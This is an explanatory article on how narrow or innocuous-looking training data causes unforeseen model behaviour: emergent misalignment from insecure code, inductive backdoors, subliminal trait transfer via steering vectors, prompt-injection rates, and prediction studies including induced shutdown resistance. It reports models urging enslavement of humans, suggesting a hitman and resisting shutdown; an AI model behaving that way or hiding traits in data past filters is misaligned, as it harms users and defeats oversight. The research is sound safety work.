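The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that dropping the practice against hostile agents also made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In Anthropic's tests of models operating a computer, with the models reasoning first and without extra safeguards, single attacks succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% against Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 did better in web browsing, at 31.5% compared with 40.0% for Opus 4.7, but the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which put the older model at a disadvantage.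 The results are compatible with thezvi's explanation, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. Anthropic is working on new training to improve the model's business skills while keeping it honest.

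## Narrow training data that changes behaviour elsewhere

OpenAI easily connected ChatGPT's mentions of goblins with their cause once it looked, because the same words appeared in the training and in the unwanted answers. Fine-tuning can also have side effects that don't resemble the training data.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw, such as a file that anyone on the computer could alter. The responses didn't mention the flaws. On new coding tasks, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

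The researchers measured this with eight open questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Another language model scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Models trained this way said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

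The researchers compared the insecure-code model with three others. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. Another learned to accept harmful requests, which the insecure-code model usually still refused. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users explicitly asked for vulnerable code for educational purposes, such as a security class. None of the three became misaligned in the same broad way. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the requests differed.

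Other kinds of narrow training data can have the same effect as insecure code. Betley and colleagues cite later experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect also appeared when the team fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained, without the training that turns a language model into a polite assistant. This model answered everything with code, so they placed their questions inside a programming task, where it gave misaligned answers at a high rate. They warn against relying on the exact figure, since a malicious message inside a program can count as both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

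A few flawed examples in a good dataset are probably much less dangerous. In one follow-up study they cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

### Old bird names

The side effects are not always malicious. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on just 208 examples. In each, the user asked for a bird species and the response was a 19th-century name no longer in use. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations that didn't mention birds. It said that the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889, and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

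Other small datasets had similar effects. After learning to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, the model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. After learning to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The researchers repeated some of their experiments on other companies' models, so the effect is not specific to GPT-4.1.

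A held-out test with more questions about birds would have shown only that the model had learned the old names, and someone reading the 208 training examples would have seen only those names.

### Inferring who would write such data

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the result by asking what kind of speaker would have produced the training data. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which compares two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ in the light of data $D$:

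$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Suppose a 19th-century speaker gives an outdated bird name in half of all answers, and a modern assistant does so in one answer out of 100. Each training example with an outdated name then multiplies the odds in favour of the 19th-century speaker by 50, so ten examples multiply them by about $10^{17}$.

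But a third hypothesis fits the data just as well: the speaker is modern on every subject except birds. The bird examples are equally probable under this hypothesis and $H_1$, so the first factor is 1 and the odds depend only on the second, which represents how plausible the model found each hypothesis before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 had learned from many texts by 19th-century writers and presumably from none by someone who writes like them only when naming birds. $H_1$ therefore starts far ahead, and adding more bird names would not reduce its lead. Adding modern answers to other questions should reduce it, because a 19th-century speaker is very unlikely to give them.

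The same reasoning applies to the insecure code. A helpful assistant would almost never add a security flaw to someone's program without saying so, but would readily supply one to a user who needed it for a class. Betley and colleagues likewise suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. They also cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature in a model. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active in response to requests unrelated to coding.

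This explanation came after the results, and its supporters do not claim that it can predict what a new dataset will do. It is also incomplete, because an incompetent programmer would write insecure code too, and it does not explain why a model should learn malice rather than incompetence. Gradient descent does not calculate these odds either, but at most behaves roughly as if it did.

### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

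*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model trained to write insecure code usually changes its behaviour elsewhere too, a result that had surprised experts. The researchers managed to train the narrow behaviour alone by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, the measure that Zhao and colleagues used to contain habits such as mentioning goblins. They could then compare a narrowly misaligned model with a broadly misaligned one.

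The broad solution had a lower loss, was less sensitive to small disturbances, and had more influence on how the model handled the kind of text it was pretrained on. Betley, Cocola and colleagues mention a related finding that, for malicious medical advice, the narrow solution needed larger changes to the weights to fit the training data equally well.

This resembles the simplicity bias behind shortcuts, because general malice is an easier rule to learn than malice confined to a single subject. The finding is compatible with the idea that the model infers an author and favours the broader hypothesis from the start. It makes that initial advantage measurable but does not explain where it comes from, though pretraining is the obvious candidate.

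Soligo and colleagues also found that models trained on different harmful datasets represented general misalignment with the same direction in their activations. If that were always true, developers could monitor or suppress a single direction.

### Misalignment as ordinary generalisation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it does not hold everywhere and that the effect depends much more on the particular training data. They collected 822 requests that real users had sent to chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning the model, they measured how far its activations for each request were from its average activations for the training requests. They then fine-tuned it and scored its answers.

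Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to requests that were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. These figures overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single request, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 requests and reported the network layer that gave the best result. The pattern also appeared in many other layers. They also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning contained information about which questions would later get bad answers.

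Li and colleagues also found that the same material produced about half as much misalignment on average when they rewrote it as code instead of advice. This probably explains part of the difference between the original insecure-code dataset and the later advice datasets, which resemble the test questions more closely.

There is strong evidence against a single misalignment direction. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found with insecure code, as a developer might if they thought it was universal, raised the rate to 15.28%.

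Li and colleagues also reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, the correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, though it ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. The comparison shows that fine-tuning differs from an instruction to be evil, but a model could still acquire a persona that appears more readily in familiar settings.

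Distance also doesn't explain why the insecure dataset causes misalignment and the secure one doesn't, which the persona explanation covers. Li and colleagues calculate distance from the training requests alone, and both datasets contain the same requests, so their distances are the same. Distance therefore helps to explain where a change will show up, but the nature of the change must depend on the responses. The three explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest, except on whether one internal direction underlies every case, where the evidence favours Li and colleagues.

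### Problems with measuring the effect

Most of these results rely on another language model to judge which answers are misaligned. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, show how this can inflate the measured rate of misalignment. They fine-tuned a small model on ordinary datasets, including customer service and fiction, and many of the answers that the judge model labelled misaligned were other kinds of failure. The fiction model answered a question about diving safety with a rambling comic story. The customer-service model said it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of a socket, which the researchers attributed to ignorance rather than ill will.

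The rates of misalignment fell when Hao and Andrews described the training data to the judge and asked it to ignore answers that merely carried over the training subject or style. The finance and fiction models still showed traces of misalignment on certain kinds of question. A researcher from the original insecure-code study replied that he had checked by hand that the judge worked properly for GPT-4o. He added that the problem matters more for comparing the size of the effect between models than for showing that the effect exists.

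Details of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. With lengths evened out, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, so the quick correction was not evidence that the problem had gone for good.

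The largest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. Instead of eight questions they used 3,202, covering eight behaviours such as deception, discrimination and flattering the user. They left out questions on the subject of the training data and trained matching models on good answers to the same requests. For each behaviour they calculated

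$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

where $r$ is how often the behaviour appeared before fine-tuning and $r'$ how often it appeared afterwards. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it covers half the remaining distance to 100%. The table shows five of the eight models, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
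| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The matching models trained on good answers hardly changed, which is good evidence that the effect is real. But the size of the effect varied enormously and had no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8's score may be so low because its unusual design left much of the network untouched by the training method. Each combination was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

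Scores on the original eight questions tracked the overall amount of change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over these models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18, so a developer who ran only those questions would have concluded that the training had done no harm.

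### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these cases, a person who knew about the side effect could find some connection to the training data. The connection was already faint in another of Betley and colleagues' experiments. They instructed a model to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained GPT-4o on the lists with the instruction removed. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the lists. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, which might have made a careful reader suspicious.

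In subliminal learning, there is no such clue. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the standard example. Researchers tell a model, called the teacher, that it loves owls and ask it for lists of random-looking numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, called the student, on those numbers. The student never received the instruction about owls, but it becomes much more likely to choose the owl when someone asks for its favourite animal.

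Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Because of subliminal learning, a filter like the one OpenAI used on creature words might remove every mention of a habit and still leave data that trains a model to have it, although nobody has tested this for the goblin habit. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that even someone who traced a strange behaviour to the right dataset might not see how the two were related.

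### A shift inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer the most detailed explanation of how this happens. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. The team calculated one such vector for the teacher and another for the student:

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

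$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_1(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is the original model's activations, $h_1$ is the student's activations after fine-tuning, $x$ is a request, and $s$ is the system prompt, which either states the trait or is neutral. The first vector is the average change in the teacher's activations caused by the instruction to love an animal. The second is the average change in the student's activations caused by training on the numbers.

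As training went on, the two vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions. When a student learned from numbers written under a neutral prompt, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

The researchers then tested whether this shift was a cause. They left the teacher's instruction in place but removed the shift from its activations while it wrote the numbers, and students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they gave a teacher the shift without the instruction, its numbers passed on the trait. Undoing the student's own shift after training removed more than half of the new behaviour, so the shift accounts for most of the effect but not all of it.

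Unrelated numbers can carry a trait because the shift in the teacher's activations affects everything it writes. The shift makes the teacher mention owls more often and slightly changes which numbers it chooses. Removing the mentions of owls leaves the altered choice of numbers. When the student learns to predict those numbers, each training step pushes its activations slightly towards the same shift, which also affects its other answers, including those about animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work that found most of the signal in the few places where teachers with different traits would have written different things.

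This also explains why some traits do not transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that animals whose vectors had little effect when added directly to the model generally transferred poorly. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and these animals did not transfer at all. Students also learned random steering vectors, but these had no particular meaning and so produced no recognisable trait.

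### How weak connections add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe a more general mechanism that does not need a teacher with a hidden instruction. They start from an approximation that earlier work had found to hold reasonably well in language models:

$$\log P(r\mid p,s)\approx\langle\phi(s),\,\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

The left side is the log of the probability that a model gives response $r$ to request $p$ under system prompt $s$. The right side multiplies two lists of numbers, one that depends only on the system prompt and one that depends only on the request and response. Every behaviour that a system prompt can describe, such as loving owls, then corresponds to a direction $v$, and every training example leans slightly towards or away from it. The total lean of $n$ examples is

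$$\Big\langle v,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(p_i,r_i)\Big\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle v,\,\psi(p_i,r_i)\rangle$$

Fine-tuning moves a model towards a behaviour if the combined effect of the training examples is large enough, even when no single example has much to do with that behaviour. Weak proxies for race or gender add up in much the same way.

To see why quantity matters, suppose that each example leans towards owls by 0.01 on average, with a random variation of about 1. In 100 examples, the consistent part adds up to 1 and the random part to about 10, which hides the lean. In 40,000 examples, the consistent part adds up to 400 and the random part to about 200. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) observes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples, which fits this calculation. Reading a sample of a few dozen examples would therefore not reveal the lean.

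Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the theory on an ordinary collection of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. By choosing pairs that all leaned the same way, they made a model reply in Spanish although the data contained no Spanish. Other subsets gave models a favourite animal or a malicious persona. These experiments show that ordinary data contain enough weak connections to change a model, but not how often this happens by accident. The researchers selected the examples on purpose, and in an unselected dataset many of the leanings would presumably cancel out.

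### When traits fail to transfer

The number experiments work mainly when the teacher and student are copies of the same model. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen, so the effect of a shift on random-looking numbers seems to be specific to each model. But the subsets chosen by Aden-Ali and colleagues also worked on models from other families, probably because ordinary sentences contain connections of meaning that different models share, while lists of numbers contain few.

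Researchers disagree about whether the training method matters. Most experiments used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three models when they adjusted all the weights instead. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a dispute over whether this result makes the effect an artefact of low-rank training or gives a clue to how it works. But *subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) reports that transfer also occurs with higher-rank training, which adjusts more numbers, but needs many more distinct examples. With preference data like that of Aden-Ali and colleagues, it found that transfer grew stronger as the rank increased. Developers therefore can't assume that full fine-tuning prevents transfer.

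Whether the trait transferred also depended on the optimiser, the procedure that turns the loss into changes in the weights. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the trait transferred with Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, in which a few very large updates drowned out the signal. They note that another team did get transfer with plain gradient descent, but they could not reproduce that result. Developers commonly train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, so this dependence offers little protection in practice.

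A reward signal can also pass on a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student model picked up a judge model's hidden preference even though the student never saw the teacher's text and received only the judge's scores. The researchers detected no transfer when they gave judges the same preference using other data or another model.

### Traces in a whole dataset

A dataset as a whole may reveal a pattern even when single examples reveal nothing. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied datasets written by models with a hidden leaning, such as a fondness for Catholicism or the United Kingdom. A filter had removed every explicit reference to the subject, but such data can still pass the leaning on, even to models from other companies.

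Jürß and Liò used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They averaged these lists over all the answers in a dataset with a particular leaning and subtracted the average for answers to the same questions by models without that leaning. Then they looked for the words closest in meaning to the result. For a dataset leaning towards Catholicism, these included "compassion", "dignity" and "religion". For one leaning towards the United Kingdom, they included "telly" and "bloke".

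The researchers counted a success when at least one of the 20 closest words was related to the hidden subject, and combined successes and false alarms into a score where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The method scored 0.83 when they could compare the dataset with answers from a clean copy of the model that wrote it. The score fell to 0.46 when they had only other models for comparison, because each model has its own style and comparing with a different model doesn't cancel out the style of the one that wrote the dataset.

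A laboratory checking data from its own models could often make the better comparison. The words usually indicate a general area, such as religion, rather than the exact subject, and a dataset biased against Catholicism might produce much the same list as one biased in favour of it. The test datasets were also easier than most real ones, because every answer came from a model with the leaning, and each dataset contained only one leaning.

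## Why developers fail to foresee the patterns

The developers of the health program, Amazon's hiring tool and ChatGPT found the unintended patterns only after they had built the systems. Developers miss such patterns for two reasons, which need different remedies.

Developers can fail to foresee a pattern because they have a blind spot, meaning that a particular person or group would not think to look for that kind of pattern. A team may overlook a fault that affects only people unlike themselves, while someone with different experience might notice it at once. Developers can also miss a pattern because of limits that all people have. There may be more possible patterns than anyone could check, or no human reader would see the link between the data and the fault.

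When everyone who reviews a system has the same blind spot, adding similar reviewers does not help. A different kind of reviewer may catch the fault if the blind spot comes from the reviewers' similar backgrounds, but if it is common to all people, developers need better tests or tools. It is often hard to tell beforehand which case applies, because nobody raises the problem in either case.

### Gender Shades

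The best-known example of a fault that developers overlooked comes from face-analysis software. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that a face-detection program did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Because two existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), they assembled a more balanced one, with 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

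The table gives the share of people whose gender each program got wrong. The last row comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested updated versions of the programs.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
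| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned women, after the updates | 1.5% | 4.1% | 17.0% |

An ordinary test would have hidden most of this. Microsoft's program was wrong for 0.7% of lighter-skinned people and 12.9% of darker-skinned people. On a collection in which 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, its overall error would be only about 2.4%. Splitting the results by skin type alone would not always have been enough either. Face++ did equally well on lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men, so anyone who checked only men would have found no difference.

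The updates show that the companies could reduce the errors once they knew about them. But publishing the problem evidently did not lead everyone in the industry to fix it. Raji and Buolamwini tested programs from two companies that the original audit had not covered and found much the same fault. Amazon's was wrong for 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's for 22.5%.

*Gender Shades* tested the programs but did not compare the teams that built them, so its figures cannot show that more diverse teams would have caught the errors. Buolamwini's experience with the mask suggests that who examines a program affects which errors are noticed. However, a company could also have found the errors without changing its staff, by testing on a balanced collection and reporting the results for each group separately.

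*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), a later and much larger audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the same difficulty. It tested 189 programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched different people more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Some programs from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. Their developers may have thought to check Asian faces, or may only have had more Asian faces in their training data.

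### What practitioners say they missed

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners. The products included chatbots, web search, speech recognition and tutoring software. Teams often struggled to anticipate which groups of people and which forms of unfairness they needed to consider for their product.

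In their first round of interviews, the researchers asked product managers whether they had ever come across a fairness problem. If a manager could not think of one, they asked about surprising or unexpected issues, and some managers then realised they had a relevant case. These managers had seen the failure but had not recognised it as a fairness problem, so they would probably not have planned a test for the next one.

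News reports also exposed faults. Holstein and colleagues found some of their interviewees by searching for articles about biased products and contacting the teams responsible. The teams also wanted help auditing more proactively, which suggests that much of their checking began after something had gone wrong. OpenAI started counting how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins only after users had complained about its manner.

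A team that suspects a problem may still be unable to test for it. The available methods for measuring unfairness usually need each person's demographic details, and the interviewees often had these only for larger groups. Interviewees also worried about blind spots among the people they relied on outside the team, such as the online workers who label data and the volunteers who try out products.

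These interviews are good evidence of what developers found difficult but not of how often they missed faults. Many people the researchers approached declined to take part, often because they feared their company's name would reach the press. The study also predates today's chatbots, which people use for far more purposes than the products it covered.

*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports interviews with 25 professionals on four AI projects, including facial recognition and accessibility tools, at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees thought that diverse teams were better at spotting bias, questioning assumptions and understanding the people a system would affect. But the researchers chose the projects partly for convenience, all at one company, and collected perceptions instead of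 counting the faults that different teams found. Measuring the effect of a team's composition would require comparing teams.

### Too many groups to check

Suppose a team has no blind spots about people and can list every attribute that might matter. It may still have far too much to check. Take 30 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a person is over 65, wears glasses or lives in a city. A subgroup can combine up to three of them, as "women over 65 who do not wear glasses" does. Each attribute defines two groups, each pair of attributes defines four and each set of three defines eight, so the total is

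$$2\binom{30}{1}+4\binom{30}{2}+8\binom{30}{3}=60+1{,}740+32{,}480=34{,}280$$

Nobody could think carefully about each of these subgroups, but a computer could test them all. Chance alone would then produce many apparent faults. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the search will flag about 343 subgroups even if the system treats every subgroup equally well.

Now suppose that 20 subgroups really get worse results, and that the tests catch all of them. The team will have to investigate about 363 flagged subgroups, and only about 1 in 18 will have a real fault. It can reduce the false alarms by requiring stronger evidence. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole search to 5%, each test must raise a false alarm no more than about once in 700,000 times. The team then needs roughly three times as many examples from each subgroup to detect a fault of a given size as reliably as before.

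A test set may contain few or no examples of a particular subgroup. If one person in ten has each of three unrelated attributes, only one in a thousand has all three, and a test set of 10,000 people will contain about ten of them. Even if the system fails for a fifth of such people, it has about an 11% chance of making no mistakes on those ten. A diverse team cannot remove these problems, but its members may know which of the 34,280 subgroups to check first. Testing a few subgroups chosen in advance produces far fewer false alarms than testing all of them.

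The count also covers only attributes that someone has listed. Nobody's background would make them likely to suspect that formal words such as "elucidate" could trigger unwanted code, as they did in Tülu 3. There are too many patterns of this kind to list, and a developer would have to consider each one across everything people ask a chatbot to do. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that large models are built for so many tasks that their creators see only a fraction of the possible uses (*The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025).

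### Hindsight bias

Once people know about a fault, they tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read that the war had ended in one of these outcomes, a different one for each group. All the students then judged how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

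Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding averages were 21% and 38%. Different groups read different endings, so most of the endings were false, and the students could not have been responding to real signs of the outcome in the text. They also judged facts in the account to be more relevant when those facts fitted the ending they had been given.

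In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students who knew an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, or to estimate how people who did not know it had answered. Their estimates were still too high, and they were largely unaware of how much knowing the outcome had influenced them.

Hindsight bias makes it hard to judge why developers missed a pattern, though it doesn't cause them to miss it. Developers have to choose which of thousands of possible faults to check for, while anyone looking back already knows which one occurred. Someone who has read that portable X-ray scanners revealed which hospital an image came from will probably think the researchers should have checked the scanners. People reviewing a failure are therefore likely to blame carelessness or a team's blind spot, even if nobody could have been expected to foresee the fault. Hindsight bias may also make developers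 too confident that they will foresee the next one. The best protection is to record people's predictions before they learn the result.

### A survey before the insecure-code results

Before publishing, the researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code surveyed other researchers who had not seen the results. The respondents judged how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible findings, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's mentions of Hitler and its hostility to humans. Owain Evans, a senior member of the team, described the survey in posts quoted by thezvi in *On Emergent Misalignment*, and The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* gives the same account.

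*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which reports some of the follow-up experiments, treats the survey as a sign of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding. The respondents were specialists, and their task was easier than that of a developer about to fine-tune a model, because they were given a list that included the right answer and the developer has no such list.

The survey is still fairly weak evidence. Evans described the ratings in words, without giving the number of respondents or their scores, so it is hard to tell how much they agreed. A rating of surprise is also less precise than a probability, and admiration for Hitler after training on code might surprise even someone who half expected the model to become generally worse.

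After publication, some people on Twitter called the result obvious. Evans pointed one of them to the survey, and the critic replied that he disagreed with the respondents. Another reader, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result but was still surprised by it. As thezvi explains, Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. That was correct, but a developer could not have used it to work out which behaviours to test.

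A commenter on Ed and Anna's post raised a more useful challenge. He argued that the effect was ordinary generalisation and listed testable predictions, including that models without assistant training would start giving misaligned answers after fewer training steps. If such predictions prove correct, they will be better evidence of understanding than a claim that the original result was obvious.

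The team had not foreseen the result either. Evans told AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, that they had trained the model for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When they asked it to rate how well its values matched human ones, it gave itself a low score (40 out of 100, according to Quanta Magazine). Jan Betley, the first author, wondered whether the model really was misaligned. The computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The malicious answers appeared only when the researchers tried harmless open questions.

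Evans at first suspected that the training had simply damaged the model. He told AXRP that the effect was probably not hard to discover, yet nobody had noticed it before November 2024. An obvious safety test, the request for napalm, had shown nothing wrong. The discovery depended on someone being curious about the answer to a question from an unrelated project.

### Predicting side effects from the data

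In November 2026, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, and the University of California, Berkeley, published a much larger test of foresight, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They note that earlier work had found only dozens of datasets with surprising side effects, either by accident or by constructing each one by hand. Their automated search produced 6,575, each with about 150 requests and answers.

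The search covered eight target behaviours:

- encouraging self-harm
- encouraging drunk driving
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- writing as if in the 19th century
- acting distressed
- favouring academia
- siding with a fictional alien civilisation.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 9,119 candidate datasets. They kept the datasets that raised the target behaviour clearly above its rate in the original model.

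Many of the datasets look harmless. One contains ordinary help with cooking and arithmetic, such as how to stretch a rotisserie chicken over two dinners and why people carry the one when adding. After training on it, the model told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine with dinner that they could definitely drive home.

Most of the side effects did not depend on the particular model. When the researchers fine-tuned five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets had a detectable effect on all five. But the share was only 53% among the datasets whose effects all three AI models on a panel had failed to identify. Some of the most surprising effects may therefore depend partly on the model, in which case nobody could predict them from the data alone.

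The team recruited 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 of the datasets. Each participant read eight of these and one control dataset that openly displayed a behaviour. The team excluded four people who misjudged the control. Most of the remaining 21 were doctoral students, and two were postdoctoral researchers. For each dataset, participants saw ten examples, could open the rest, and chose which of the eight behaviours the data would cause. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each choice and looked beyond the first ten examples in 35% of cases.

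That produced 168 predictions. The team had planned to count only the target behaviour as correct, but found afterwards that many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. To find out which, they fine-tuned the small model on each dataset twice more. They counted a prediction as correct if it named the target or any behaviour that appeared both times. A random guess is right much more often under this looser rule.

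| Who made the prediction | Correct, any behaviour the data caused | Correct, target behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |

The researchers who took part beat chance by about 13 percentage points under the looser rule and 8 under the stricter one. Each margin has a 95% interval about 14 points wide, so they probably found some signal in the data, but not much. They had some sense of when they were guessing, since their accuracy rose with their stated confidence. They had also passed an attention test, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason they didn't do better.

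### Why the model's lead is partly inflated

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 86% overstates how well it understood the datasets. It made three predictions for each of the 64 datasets, and 82 of these 192 predictions did not name the target. Of those 82, 64 were "resisting shutdown". The looser rule counted 44 of these as correct, because 43 of the datasets caused that behaviour whatever their target was. Only 12 other answers gained credit this way. The extra credit for the human researchers, by contrast, was spread over seven behaviours.

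A person who always answered "resisting shutdown", without reading the data, would have been right for about 67% of the datasets, slightly better than the researchers' 63%. The team suspects that fine-tuning only made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. They also found that ordinary training data could push some behaviours past the threshold they used. The predicting model could therefore get much of its higher score without detecting anything specific to a dataset.

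The stricter rule avoids this problem, although it marks a prediction wrong even when the predicted side effect is real. Under that rule, the model still scored 57% and the researchers 21%, so the model's lead does not depend on the shutdown answers.

The model's score also depends on how the team chose the 64 datasets. A panel of three GPT-5.6 models, including a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to identify each dataset's target. For each behaviour, the team took equal numbers of datasets where none, one, two or all three models had succeeded. This fixed the mix of datasets that were easy and hard for those models, and a different mix could have given the model a considerably higher or lower score. More expensive models were not reliably better either. Within the panel, the model that identified the most targets varied with the type of dataset.

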